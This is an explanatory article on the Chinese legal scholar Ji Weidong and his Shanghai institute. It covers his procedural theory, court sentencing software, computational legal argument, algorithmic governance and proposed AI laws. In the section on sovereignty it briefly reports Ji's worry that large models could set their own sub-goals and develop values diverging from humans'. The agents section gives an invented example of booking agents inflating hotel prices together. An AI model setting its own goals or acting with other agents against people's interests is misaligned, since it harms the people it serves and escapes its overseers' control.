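# Ji Weidong and the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies on artificial intelligence and law

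## What is the institute, and what idea of law does Ji Weidong bring to AI?

The China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies (中国法与社会研究院) is an interdisciplinary research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its scholars study law as a social practice, examining how courts and lawyers behave as well as the written rules. They study artificial intelligence both as something for the law to regulate and as a tool that Chinese courts already use. The institute's president, Ji Weidong (季卫东, born 1957), is a sociologist of law who worked on judges and legal procedure for decades before he wrote about AI. He judges a sentencing program by much the same test that he once applied to the penal codes of imperial China.

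### A university institute inside a law school

Shanghai Jiao Tong University approved the institute in April 2019, according to the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies' *上海交通大学中国法与社会研究院高级职称人才招聘启事*, a recruitment notice for senior scholars from later that year. Two of the university's web pages are consistent with that date. Its faculty profile *Cheng Jinhua* lists Cheng as a vice president of the institute from 2019, and *"Asia-Pacific and Europe (APE) Law Institutes Alliance" Established* (2019) reports that Ji, as president, chaired a meeting of 17 law institutes by June of that year. An author's note at the bookseller Abbey's instead lists Ji as president since 2018, probably confusing the presidency with the university professorship he took up when his deanship ended that year.

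The institute grew in 2019 out of the Law and Society Center, which Ji had directed at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's KoGuan School of Law since 2009. Over those ten years, the center's members helped found a socio-legal association in Shanghai under the China Law Society and launched the *Asian Journal of Law and Society* with Cambridge University Press. They also held national conferences, the first of which, in 2016, drew about 200 scholars and more than 60 graduate students, the university reported. Its co-hosts included the Shanghai Association of Law and Society, which Ji chaired.

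The new institute is a university-level body, but it still relies on the law school. The school lists it among its own centres on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Research Centers* page, and Cheng is both vice dean of the school and vice president of the institute. Another vice president, Liu Sida, works mainly elsewhere. His CV at the American Bar Foundation (2023) lists him as a professor at the University of Hong Kong.

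In its recruitment notice, the institute says its role is to do advanced social science and serve as a "non-government think tank". The Chinese text says the think-tank role applies "within an appropriate scope" (在适当范围内), a qualifier the English version omits. The term "non-government" can mislead, since the same notice offers permanent posts at what it calls a government-affiliated institution. The institute's stated mission is to explain how order and institutions change in China, and to use empirical methods and cognitive science to study the governance of very large, networked and data-driven societies. Its hiring fields already included law and AI, as well as computational law (计算法学), the study of how computers can represent and process legal rules, data and reasoning.

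Some of the work happens in smaller centres. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *法律实证研究中心* describes one of them, a Center for Empirical Legal Studies led by Cheng that draws on both the law school and the institute. Its researchers analyse court judgments statistically, evaluate judicial reforms and explore uses of large language models in legal research. They also publish their datasets on an open platform.

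### One AI research centre or two?

On 10 July 2020 the university unveiled a Center for Artificial Intelligence Governance and Law at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. Ji's institute and the university's Artificial Intelligence Institute set it up together, and Ji became its director (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2020). Its core members included the law professors Cheng, Zheng Ge and He Yuan, as well as Jin Yaohui, chief engineer of the Artificial Intelligence Institute.

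The centre's research plan covered AI governance, AI for legal work, legal uses of big data, network and data security, and institutions for governing data. At the ceremony, Zheng divided the subject more simply into the law of algorithms, meaning legal rules on matters such as transparency and data protection, and the algorithm of law, meaning the use of AI to express the law itself. The university called the centre the first institution in China to focus on AI governance and its legal issues, but did not compare it with any others.

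Four years later, a different name appears in SenseTime's *日日新，思无邪* (2024), a white paper on ethical principles for large AI models. Its title page credits a "Computational Law and AI Ethics Research Center" (计算法学与AI伦理研究中心) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University as co-producer. SenseTime is a Chinese AI company, and the white paper includes a case study of how the company governs its own SenseNova models, so it is not an outside audit.

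SenseTime's link with Ji is older than the white paper. In its report on ethics governance, SenseTime (2022) said it relied on outside help because it was a market actor with no specialist standing in ethics research, and it described close research cooperation with Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities. Ji sat on the report's steering committee as president of the institute, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua and several SenseTime executives.

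It is unclear whether the 2024 centre is the 2020 centre under a new name, and its founding date and staff are also unclear. The subjects overlap heavily, and Ji edited *Computational Law and Data Ethics* in 2024, which makes a renaming plausible. But Shanghai Jiao Tong University's profiles of him, *Ji Weidong* and its Chinese counterpart *季卫东*, still list him as director of the Center for AI Governance and Law, and both are recent enough to include a book from 2025. If the university had renamed the centre by early 2024, the profiles would probably use the new name. It seems slightly more likely that the 2024 centre is a second body, or that its name is a working label for part of the first one.

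### Ji before AI

Ji graduated in law from Peking University in 1983, then went to Japan, where he took a master's degree at Kyoto University in 1987 and a doctorate in 1993. According to the biography in Coursera's *JI Weidong 季 卫东*, he began teaching at Kobe University in 1990 and spent 1991–92 at Stanford as a visiting scholar. He was a full professor at Kobe from 1996 to 2008, then moved to Shanghai, where he was dean of the law school until 2018.

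He thus developed his main ideas about Chinese law while working abroad, where he could easily draw comparisons with Japanese and Western courts. He also took an early interest in formal methods, publishing an article in 1987 on the uses and limits of systems theory in legal research. Today he chairs the Association for Computational Law within the China Computer Federation, an unusual post for a sociologist of law.

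### What procedure is for

Ji published "The Meaning of Legal Procedure" (法律程序的意义) in the first 1993 issue of *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学). The theory he has defended since then deals with a problem common to all legal systems. Statutes cannot settle every case in advance, so somebody has to decide which witness to believe or how many years a particular theft deserves. A judge may abuse that freedom out of spite or for a bribe.

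A state can limit judges' discretion by fixing a penalty for every variant of every offence, so that the judge only looks up the answer. Or it can leave the choice with the judge and control how the judge makes it. Ji prefers the second course. On his procedural theory, legal decisions earn acceptance through fair, open procedures that allow reasoned choice and limit arbitrariness. For example, a judge may have to hear both sides in public and then give reasons that a higher court can examine. These duties leave the decision to the judge, but make it much harder to decide on grounds that the judge could not admit to.

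This is also why procedure matters apart from the outcome. If a court found exactly the right sentence in a table, the defendant would serve the same number of years as he would have after a full hearing, but nothing he said could have changed the result. A hearing gives him that chance, and if he loses anyway, he has less reason to call the sentence arbitrary. Sun Xiaoxia, another Chinese legal scholar, observed in *两种价值序列下的程序基本矛盾* (2002) that people focus on results because procedures end in judgments, rulings or elections, even though procedures have other purposes too.

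In an aside in the 1993 essay, which Ji (2021) quotes in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, he wrote that the criminal laws of every dynasty left judges almost no latitude in sentencing. If the lawmakers had owned computers, he wrote, they might have designed software for automatic sentencing. He found their motive understandable, since they wanted to prevent arbitrary judgments and went further than the West to do it. But he called the effects terrible, because "our country represses choice as well as its willfulness", and choice gives legal process its value.

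Ji selected that passage himself, with hindsight, and one aside is hardly a theory of AI. But it does show that his objection to automatic sentencing began as an objection to a style of lawmaking. He extended it to machines when courts in Shandong province began using sentencing software in 2006. By Ji's own account, Chinese scholars were already working on computer systems for criminal law when he wrote the essay. Scholars in Shanghai had won state approval for a research project on computer-aided sentencing in 1986, and a team at Wuhan University was developing a practical expert system for criminal law in 1993, the year of his essay.

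### From procedure to argument

In 2002 Ji published an article in English on judicial independence and the values of procedure, and he returned to the judge's room for choice in *Space of Choice and Judicial Discretion in China* (2004), a Kobe discussion paper. A procedure gives each side a turn to speak but leaves open what should count as a good reason. Ji's later work addresses this question with legal argumentation (法律议论), the exchange of reasons in which parties, lawyers and judges test and justify a legal conclusion.

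Ji's *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argumentation in the age of AI") opens with two theories of legal interpretation that he treats as extremes. In the first, which he associates with legal doctrine and the jurist Hans Kelsen, rules and strict deduction completely control interpretation, making it mechanical. In the second, that of the critical legal studies movement, interpretation is entirely subjective and depends on personal preference, state ideology or the interests of a ruling group.

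Under either theory, a hearing has little effect on the outcome. If deduction already fixes the answer, the parties' speeches are a formality and a computer might as well take over, while in a case decided by politics the speeches only hide the real basis of the decision. Argumentation matters only if reasons can change a decision that the rules leave partly open. The 1993 essay set out to protect this same space between fixed penalties and whim. Ji therefore worries that AI in court, even where it makes judgments more consistent, could reduce argumentation to an empty form.

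Consensus plays a fairly modest part in this theory. The two sides in a lawsuit seldom agree on the result, but under this theory they only have to accept the way of arguing, and a court then ends the argument. In his 2021 article, Ji describes this finality as the choice of a correct solution through a debate in which the fittest survives. Sun's article describes a balance in which consent restrains the arbitrariness of whoever decides and compulsion keeps consent within limits.

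Peking University Press published Ji's *Procedure and Argumentation: The Essence of Modern Rule of Law* (程序与议论) in 2025. The title adds argumentation to procedure, the only one of the two named in his 1993 title, and the subtitle presents the pair as the core of the modern rule of law.

### Can procedure be neutral?

Sun's article also provides material for a serious objection. Sun holds that every legal procedure has built-in tensions between its goal and its means, between public and professional thinking, between concern for substance and concern for form, and between the decision-maker's power and the parties' rights. These tensions can serve fairness, as with consent and compulsion, but they can also damage it and produce defects in the procedure itself. Sun asks, for instance, whether the judge or the parties should have the leading role in the fairest procedure.

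Sun was writing about procedure in general, but the point is awkward for Ji's theory. Part of the appeal of procedure is that people who disagree about values can still accept a decision. If the designer of a procedure has to favour judges over parties, or professionals over the public, the disagreement about values comes back at the design stage.

No direct reply from Ji is known. The closest is in his article on argumentation, where he accepts that legal reasoning involves values. He wants lawyers to set out the general clauses and higher-order rules behind their judgments and build an explicit system of value standards from them, which would at least let others see and dispute the choices. This is only a partial answer, because a debate about who should lead a trial also needs rules, and someone has to choose them.

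The problem also has a cultural side. In *在啟蒙傳統中的新憲政論*, a review of Ji's book on constitutionalism, Jiang Yuhao asked how transplanted institutions and values can fit local politics, culture and tradition. Discussing the Shandong software in 2021, Ji wrote that computer sentencing spread easily in China because it suited inherited ways of thinking, and because corruption and abuse of discretion had shaken public trust in judges. He takes this as a reason for caution about the software. But his theory holds that acceptance comes from fair procedure, and the Shandong program, which narrowed the judge's choice, seems to have gained a good deal of acceptance.

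## Can legal reasoning be computed, and what should AI do in court?

The Shandong program came from the Zichuan District Court. A judge entered the circumstances of an offence, and the software worked out a sentence from the relevant provisions. Engadget's *Chinese software dishes out criminal court verdicts* (2006) described the results as suggestions, so the decision formally stayed with the judge. The court had also compiled standard sentencing rules for common crimes.

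Its president, Wang Jiandong, defended the program by saying that judges in a rural, mountainous area often lacked professional skill and abused their discretion, and that software would hold them to common standards. Ji grants that computer sentencing can largely remove arbitrariness, but objects that it also removes arguments from rights or natural law, and the weighing of interests. He does not accept the United States' federal sentencing guidelines as a precedent, because he reads them as a manual for using discretion, with policy standards built in and subject to constitutional review.

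Yu Ping (2007), in *量刑与刑的量化*, agreed that Chinese sentencing was opaque and varied enormously, but denied that sentencing consists of quantifying a prison term. Yu argued that sentencing expresses society's final assessment of an offender and that courts should separate it from the decision on guilt. Zichuan used a program to address inconsistency, whereas Yu would have changed the procedure. Ji's procedural theory is in line with Yu's approach.

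### What the smart courts do

The smart court (智慧法院) is the Chinese courts' programme for handling cases digitally, and Ji warns against equating it with trial by AI. Much of it consists of office tools. The C2J system, which the Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate People's Court launched in 2012, has 35 subsystems for tasks such as filing cases, holding remote hearings and analysing documents. The Shanghai High People's Court built a larger system with a central database and 133 applications, along with a telephone service for litigants and lawyers.

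The city's "206 system" for criminal cases goes further. Ma Changshan (2020) describes it in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*. The system flags missing or defective evidence when the police want to arrest a suspect, and it shows prosecutors how often similar cases led to charges. A judge can upload a draft judgment and see how far it departs from decisions by the same court and higher courts in similar cases. If the judge stands by the draft, the system automatically sends it to the head of the division for discussion.

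Its sentencing model for theft was trained on 300,000 theft cases from across the country. The guide to homicide evidence was based mainly on 591 cases that Shanghai courts closed between 2012 and 2016. In *法律人工智能新范式*, Yu Chengfeng (2024) distinguishes between legal AI that reasons from rules and legal AI that reasons from data. The Zichuan program is close to the first type and the theft model to the second. A defence lawyer can read and dispute a sentencing rule, but can hardly do the same with a pattern drawn from 300,000 judgments.

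As president of the Shanghai High People's Court, Cui Yadong (2017) made the official case for such systems in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*. Ji, who also works in Shanghai, published an article in Chinese on AI and judicial power the following year. His 2021 article in English has essentially the same title.

### How a draft becomes a decision

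Ji's argument applies even when a human judge decides the case. He starts from caseloads that grow at double-digit rates each year and from fixed statutory deadlines. Software that drafts judgments saves time, and officially the draft is only a reference text for the judge to check and correct. Ji expects the checking to weaken because, under pressure of work and out of inertia, the judge "may rely heavily on the reference judgment sooner or later".

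At that point the people who built the software share in the decision. They chose which facts count, but they hold no judicial office and the parties cannot argue with them. Ji complains that the draft revisions of China's laws on courts and judges did not deal properly with these engineers, even though courts outsource a lot of data processing. It then becomes unclear who is responsible, because a judge can blame the software and its makers never signed the judgment. Debate in court and appeals also lose their point if the outcome depends on the program.

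An invented case shows the steps. A man takes a neighbour's electric scooter at night to get his sick mother to hospital, and returns it in the morning. The drafting program has fields for the scooter's value, the man's record and the return of the goods, but none for why he took it. It drafts a theft conviction with six months in prison. At the hearing, the defence lawyer argues that the man borrowed the scooter rather than stole it. The judge half agrees, but she has eleven other judgments due that week and would have to rewrite the draft. An alert like the one in the 206 system would also tell her superior that she had departed from similar cases, so she signs the draft. On appeal, the higher court runs the same software and sees a normal sentence. The judge never answered the lawyer's argument, which never reached the engineer who left out the field. A year later, the judgment becomes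 part of the program's training data.

Ma gives a better reason than Ji does for the trouble with appeals. If all four levels of China's courts use one algorithm, they will reach the same result and the higher courts can no longer correct the lower ones. If each level has its own algorithm, somebody must make sure that the four are equally good.

Ji concedes that software records every step, which may make it harder for a judge to shift blame. But he doubts that judges can truly answer for results that an algorithm produced. This matters to him because judges have unusual privileges, including job security and the final word. In his view, they earn these through open trials in which every decision has to survive argument.

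### Bad rules, bad data and better machines

Ji also gives reasons to expect poor drafts. Judges draw on tacit knowledge of places and relationships that they cannot write down as rules. Chinese statutes leave words such as "reasonable" undefined, and regulations from different levels and departments of government often conflict. (The English article calls these conditions "suitable for computer processing", but the argument clearly needs "unsuitable".) The data are also flawed, partly because officials falsified figures to improve performance scores. In his article on legal argumentation, Ji adds that big data can correct one judge's error while preserving errors shared across the system.

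Ji wrote in 2019 that legal dialogue systems reasoned badly because they lacked common sense, but today's language models have overcome much of that weakness. His worry about judges relying on machine-written drafts is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the software reasoning badly. A tired judge is more likely to catch a mistake in a clumsy draft than in a fluent one, so better software could easily make the reliance worse.

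### Do judges rely on the software?

Ji's argument depends entirely on judges coming to rely on drafts, but he does not measure how often they do. Early evidence suggested that they did not. Zuo Weimin (2019), in *热与冷*, found plenty of official enthusiasm for legal AI but little real use. Judges in one city told him that their tool for finding similar cases returned poor matches, covered only a few provinces and had gaps of several years. Many turned to commercial search services instead. Some judges in Jiangsu said they did not use their province's smart trial system at all.

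This casts doubt on Ji's timing more than on his argument. Zuo blames the cold reception largely on technology rather than attitudes, so judges might well use tools that worked. He wants better legal AI and law schools that teach statistics and computer science. He also points out that published judgments leave out the discussions among judges and in the courts' adjudication committees, where the real reasons often lie, and more computing power will not fix that. A model trained on the published text learns how courts justify decisions, which may differ from how they reach them.

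Liu Yanhong is harsher in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019), where she accuses legal scholars of inventing false problems, such as the legal personality of robots, and of passing off cash machines as AI. She regards most court AI as a convenience, and argues that replacing a clerk's typing with speech recognition differs little from the earlier move away from handwriting. Liu works on the subject herself, since her article and Ji's article on argumentation both acknowledge grants for major national projects with the same title, on big data and the modernisation of trials.

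The abstract of Ji's 2021 article is easy for Liu to criticize, because it opens by calling the AI singularity "imminent", with machines about to "play the role of God". But his argument about drafts assumes only that judges are busy and court software is outsourced, and a system that reports a judge's departures to a superior does more than replace typing. Liu is also fairly close to Ji in worrying that developers could write their own biases into opaque court software.

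Ji is not known to have replied directly to Zuo, Ma or Liu, but in the article on argumentation he concedes that legal AI was still far from its goals and fit only for limited, fairly elementary tasks. This answers part of what Zuo and Liu say. The wider dispute has continued. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓*, trace the charge of "academic bubbles" to the field's neglect of basic legal theory. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, reports that digital law research is still often accused of being anti-intellectual.

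The courts' rules are now consistent with Ji's conclusion. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* took effect on 8 December 2022. Under article 5, AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its results serve only as a reference, the person who makes the decision is responsible for it, and users may refuse AI's help or stop using it at any time.

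On paper, this settles who decides, but Ji already assumes in his argument that the draft is only a reference. In the same document, the Supreme People's Court supports AI drafting of legal documents (article 8) and alerts for judgments that deviate from the norm (article 10). A judge may close the drafting tool, but the alerts come under court management, and it is unclear whether the right to refuse covers them. Article 6 requires that responsible bodies be able to inspect and test the systems. The opinions do not expressly require anyone to tell the parties that software drafted a judgment, so the man with the scooter might never find out.

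Article 16 treated language models for judicial use as a research task, but courts have since begun using them. In 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began using a language-model system to assist trials, and the Supreme People's Court released a legal model under the name of its Faxin platform. Wei Bin argued in *法律科技的变革* (2024) that legal technology should return to an auxiliary role, which suggests he thinks it had gone beyond that role.

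None of these scholars measured how often judges sign a draft unchanged, so Ji's prediction is plausible but unproven. The courts could test it by comparing drafts with final judgments and counting how often a hearing changed the result.

### Can a computer handle legal argument?

Ji accepts a role for computers in legal reasoning. His work on argumentation belongs to computational law, which Shen Weixing and Liu Yun present in *法学研究新范式* as a new paradigm for legal research. His two articles are in some tension. In the one on judicial power, he says that software cannot properly represent the meta-rules that decide which of two valid rules takes priority, but in the one on argumentation, he asks lawyers to write such meta-rules down so that computers can process them.

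Ji begins by reprinting a list of 64 standard arguments that the German jurist Gerhard Struck published in 1971. Some are familiar maxims, such as that nobody may judge their own case or that doubt favours the accused. One of the stranger ones is that two people with equal claims to something indivisible should draw lots. Software could search the list for arguments relevant to a dispute. In the scooter case, it might find two that the drafting program had no field for, that the law permits necessary acts and that it allows exceptions in extreme misfortune.

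Ji breaks some arguments down further. Estoppel, for example, stops people from contradicting an earlier statement that someone else relied on. Under one of his five rules for it, a court should apply estoppel if the person who relied on the statement would lose more from the contradiction than the person who made it would lose from being held to it. A computer can make that comparison once someone has put figures on both losses. But the catalogue also contains the argument that whatever a statute clearly lays down is appropriate, which conflicts with exceptions for misfortune. Ji admits that the catalogue is untidy and itself a subjective hypothesis.

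He proposes organising the debate with a shared protocol, a set of permitted moves that both people and software would recognise. Each step has the parts that the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin found in ordinary arguments, including a claim, the facts behind it, a possible rebuttal and a measure of how strong the claim is. A party may make a claim, concede or deny a point, cite a rule, offer an argument or a rebuttal, or withdraw. Other rules assign speaking turns and the burden of proof. In the scooter case, the defence's denial that the man meant to keep the scooter would stay on the record as an open point. Ji does not say whether a judge would have to answer it before signing, or who would translate untidy courtroom speech into these moves.

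### Putting numbers on values

The hardest part is deciding which argument should win. Ji draws on the Japanese scholar Hirata Hayato, who treats a legal value judgment as a function of the lawyer and the legal environment. In a civil case, the function would score an outcome separately for fairness, impartiality, speed and economy, then combine the scores. An AI system would look for the outcome with the highest total. Combining the scores requires weights, and Ji suggests deriving some of them from the links between arguments.

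His own example has six arguments, here called A to F. C is linked to A, B, D and E. D and E are also linked to each other and to F. C has the most links, with four. But a link to a well-connected argument may deserve to count for more, so the next round gives each argument the sum of its neighbours' link counts. F gets six because its two neighbours have three links each. This step is repeated until the proportions between the scores settle. The last two columns are scaled so that the highest score in each is 1.

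| Argument | Links | After one round | Score by links | Settled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Ji's published table gives C a settled score of 0.89 and ranks it third. This appears to be a mistake, because the figure matches the ratio after one round, eight to nine, whereas the full calculation ends in a three-way tie. The error doesn't damage his theory, but it shows how easily a wrong ranking can seem objective, and few defendants could have caught it.

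A larger problem is that links measure how connected an argument is, not how much it should matter. Ji cites a study by Fowler and colleagues that used citations among 26,681 decisions to rank the importance of US Supreme Court precedents. Lawyers can check such a ranking against what they know about famous cases, but they have no similar check for how much weight mercy should have against deterrence. Ji also suggests counting how often principles appear in the media and in online opinion. This is hard to reconcile with his own view of procedure, since the rule that doubt favours the accused is likely to be least popular in the cases where a defendant most needs it.

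Ma sees real value in pooling past decisions, because a model can draw on far more cases than any judge and treats identical inputs identically. His main objection is that justice has no agreed ranking of values to compute. He mentions Liao Dan, who forged hospital stamps to get his wife more than 170,000 yuan of treatment for kidney failure. In 2012 a Beijing court convicted him of fraud but suspended his three-year sentence. A program could fit weights to that result afterwards, but it could not have reached the result beforehand unless somebody had decided how much it should count that his wife was dying.

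The pooling works best if judges make their errors independently, but they stop doing so once they all start from the same draft.

Ji's programme would at least make such choices visible, unlike a hidden pattern in old judgments. He insists that legal experts supervise machine learning and that court systems leave room for argument. Qiu Zeqi, Li Haolin, Zhang Pingwen and colleagues (2025) have since proposed similar groundwork in *专家知识数据化与文科智能*, using law as their example. They would define the expert knowledge, restructure it and design a way to turn it into data. For Ji's purposes, the parties would also need a way to challenge the experts' weights during a trial, and he has not said how.

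## How does Ji think algorithms, data and AI agents should be governed?

Algorithmic governance means using algorithms to make or steer decisions about people, along with the legal rules that control such use. Ji asks the same question about it that he asks about judges, which is whether the people affected can contest a choice that someone else has made for them. People whom an algorithm turns down for a loan or stops at a station gate often get no hearing, while a defendant in a Chinese court at least gets one.

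Ji considers how to govern algorithms, data and AI agents at the level of states in *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*. The article appeared in the 2024 volume of the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, which his center launched.

### How power moves to the people who write code

Ji begins his account with permissive laws. In 1996 the US Congress exempted internet platforms from liability for what their users publish, and American courts read the exemption broadly. China also encouraged online business and let companies accumulate data. The platforms started as carriers of information, but they began to manage whole communities through code and technical standards once they saw how valuable the data were. In China they regulated trade on their sites in place of the government. They also changed who issues money, rates people's credit and imposes sanctions, and Ji compares them to the East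 India Company.

His main example is Sesame Credit, a scoring system linked to Alibaba's payment service, Alipay. A score could affect whether someone rented a car, stayed in a hotel, bought insurance or travelled abroad. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court signed a cooperation agreement with Sesame Credit, hoping to use data on people's assets, spending and whereabouts to enforce judgments. A debtor can appeal against a judgment, but the score comes from a private company's formula.

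Ji sees a growing imbalance, as sensors and phones make people easier to observe while machine learning makes the algorithms used to judge them harder to understand. Officials can then blame the algorithm for a bad decision. This threatens the constitutional order as he describes it, in which property rights and human rights limit the state and also justify its power. Citizens can hardly enforce those limits if they can't tell who made a decision.

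### Whose rights over data?

In the article, Ji defends individuals' right to privacy, which he regards as the basis of all other freedoms, and their legal claim to the economic value of data. He defends these rights first against platforms and other intermediaries that control access to the data. But he also fears an alliance between platforms and the state, which he calls an "Algorithmic Leviathan" after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. Such an alliance would leave people much less room to choose for themselves.

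The protection he has in mind is partly technical. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so people can deal with each other without a company holding everyone's records. Ji thinks it could define and protect each person's claim to the value of data, but he does not explain how to calculate that claim. A ledger that resists tampering is also poorly suited to personal data, since people often want a record corrected or deleted.

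Some of Ji's own examples count against the idea. In blockchain games, he writes, a small group of players can install bots on many computers and dominate the digital resources. He calls them "privatised Algorithmic Leviathans". China has also developed a "sovereign blockchain", which a white paper from the city of Guiyang first proposed in 2016. It keeps the shared ledger but adds government surveillance and technical intervention, which removes much of the protection against the state. Ji describes this fairly neutrally, as a way to prevent uncontrolled dealings between individuals.

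He is blunter about the pandemic. He says pop-up warnings and red health codes on people's phones "electronically shackled" certain groups, but he doesn't specify what claim a person with a red code should have against the agency that assigned it. His argument for data rights is much more specific about companies than about the government.

### Is the state getting weaker or stronger?

Ji argues that digital technology has both weakened and strengthened the state. In his view, platforms, blockchains and large AI models have weakened digital sovereignty, which is a state's claim to control the data, networks and platforms that operate within its territory. Chinese companies had launched 79 language models by May 2023 and 238 by the end of that October, and Ji worries that such models could set their own sub-goals and develop values very different from those of humans. He argues that the state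 has also used the same technologies to gain "unprecedented power" over its population.

He calls this a paradox, but a state can lose its monopoly on making rules and still reach further into people's lives than before if the two changes involve its relations with different parties. Through the Sesame Credit agreement, for example, courts stood to gain power over debtors while coming to depend on a company for that power.

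But the evidence for the two halves is uneven. By Ji's own account, platforms grew because legislatures and courts gave them room, and Beijing tightened its control over them in 2020. Since the government could take power back that quickly, it had probably delegated it rather than lost it. Ji gives no example of a state losing control of anything important to blockchains. The danger from large models is a forecast, and he also describes the Chinese government supporting dozens of them with a national supercomputing network and common standards.

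During Shanghai's 2022 lockdown, some residents arranged deliveries of daily necessities themselves, and volunteer "heads of the building" organised COVID tests. Ji counts both as a retreat of sovereignty. The deliveries fit that description, but the testing extended the state's reach, because the volunteers helped to carry out the government's mass-testing policy in every building.

His evidence mostly shows a stronger state, at least in China. He also explains why restraining it is hard. Modern Western law reached China along with unequal treaties and foreign courts' privileges, so reformers came to link modernisation with the defence of national sovereignty. An argument for limiting the state can therefore sound like an argument for weakening the country.

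### Due process for code

Ji's remedy extends his procedural theory. He defines legal due process as a process that lets people argue on free and equal terms, and he insists that software cannot replace it. But in a digital state, many procedures work only after someone has translated them into code. He therefore also wants technical due process, an idea that the American legal scholar Danielle Citron developed in 2008. It covers who wrote the code, who controls those people, whether they must justify the code before use or correct it afterwards, and what limits apply to digital surveillance.

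An invented case shows what this might require. A woman's health code turns red and she can't board her train. Before launching the system, the city would have had to publish and defend the rule that turns a code red. A log would show which data triggered the change, and an official with the power to overrule the program would hear her objection. Ji does not work through a case like this, so it is unclear how many of these measures he would insist on.

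He also suggests that AI systems should check and balance each other. That would help if separate bodies controlled them, but if a city ran both the health code and the program auditing it, the audit would not be independent.

Procedures also need some agreement on values, and Ji looks for it in the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which he likens to a new social contract. UN members adopted the compact in September 2024, but it is not binding, and the governments that agreed to it are the ones whose power he wants to limit. Ji ends the article unsure whether the rule of law can restrain the Algorithmic Leviathan.

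### Innovation and restraint

The same article contains his earlier thoughts on regulation, which are fairly general. He wants China to learn from American experience in deciding when platforms should be immune from liability, and he favours digital watermarks on AI-generated content. He lists other people's proposals for large models, including a pause in development and stronger regulation, without choosing between them. He also thinks a state with unlimited power "can easily stifle the vigour of innovation", so rights against the state may help inventors too. This point is unusual in a debate where people often treat safeguards as obstacles to progress.

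He returned to the subject at a Hong Kong forum in October 2025. The magazine *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀) published his remarks the following June as *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"). Ji contrasts people who want strict regulation of AI research with accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. He spends nearly the whole essay on the accelerationists because, he says, legal theorists have neglected them. He focuses on Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin, who would run the state like a company and let market signals or algorithms replace public opinion.

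Ji sees their influence in Donald Trump's second administration, including the cuts to the federal bureaucracy and the closeness of technology executives to the White House. He also cites a bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In a note, he adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed US agencies in April 2026 and led them to start intervening.

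The essay contains no proposal for Chinese law, but Ji's main fear is the same as in 2024, that technology companies and the state will combine. He now sees this danger in Washington, though he also remarks that Land, who moved to Shanghai after leaving his British university, seems to have found his model of the future in the city's skyscrapers and AI conferences.

### Agents as actors

An AI agent (智能体) can plan tasks and carry them out with tools, as well as answer questions. Ji wrote about agents for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 15 June 2026, in *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭* ("The complexity of governing agents and its mastery by law"). He compares a chatbot to an adviser who talks but never acts, and older software agents to helpers that mechanically follow orders. The new agents decide for themselves when to use which tool, have long-term memory, and learn by trial and error. Ji describes the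 change as a leap from passive tool to "acting subject" (行为主体).

That phrase describes how an agent behaves and does not make it a legal person that could own property or stand trial. For instance, a company's delivery robot may choose its own route, but the company remains liable for any accident.

Ji considers groups of agents far harder to govern than single ones. When agents divide up work and respond to each other, the group can behave in ways that nobody could predict from its members. Suppose a thousand travellers send agents to find rooms for a holiday weekend. Some agents book three hotels each, planning to cancel two later. A hotel's pricing agent treats the extra bookings as a surge in demand and raises its rates, so the other agents book earlier and hold more rooms. Prices double even though no more people are travelling than usual, no one ordered the increase, and each agent's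 log shows sensible decisions.

This is a problem for Ji's idea of technical due process. Asking programmers to justify their code works well when one program makes one decision. Here every programmer could give a decent justification, because the harm comes from the programs in combination. Rules for such cases would probably also have to cover whoever runs the marketplace.

According to the summary under the essay's headline, timely legislation specifically for agents is needed to prevent social risks while the technology changes so quickly. A law on medical AI covers one field, but agents work in every field, so Ji's proposal is closer to China's existing rules for particular technologies, such as generative AI. A law on agents would also be compatible with a general AI law.

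### One law or several?

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the legislature. Chinese scholars had by then been arguing about a general law for three years. Two groups of scholars wrote their own versions.

The first was *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft by experts from several universities and a government-linked research academy. It would grade AI by its importance and the harm it could do, with extra duties for "critical AI", which includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size. Developers and providers would have to name a responsible person and assess the risks at least once a year.

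Article 35 comes close to what Ji wants. It would let people whose interests an AI system significantly affects demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have it remade with human participation. But it puts the duties on AI providers. For administrative decisions, Article 69 allows AI output only as a reference. Ji distrusts the same rule in court because he expects busy judges to rely on the AI output anyway.

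The rival draft, the Model Law 2.0, came from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhou Hui explained it in *人工智能法* ("The AI law"), a 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues. His group feared that vague risk grades would leave companies uncertain, so it proposed a list of AI development and services that need a licence. Services outside the list would not need a licence but would have to register once they had enough users. Research and development outside the list would need neither a licence nor registration. In the same symposium, Cheng Ying recommended a broadly worded general law, with separate laws for fields such as self-driving cars and medicine. Zhang Linghan, in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), also wanted a law of general provisions to promote development.

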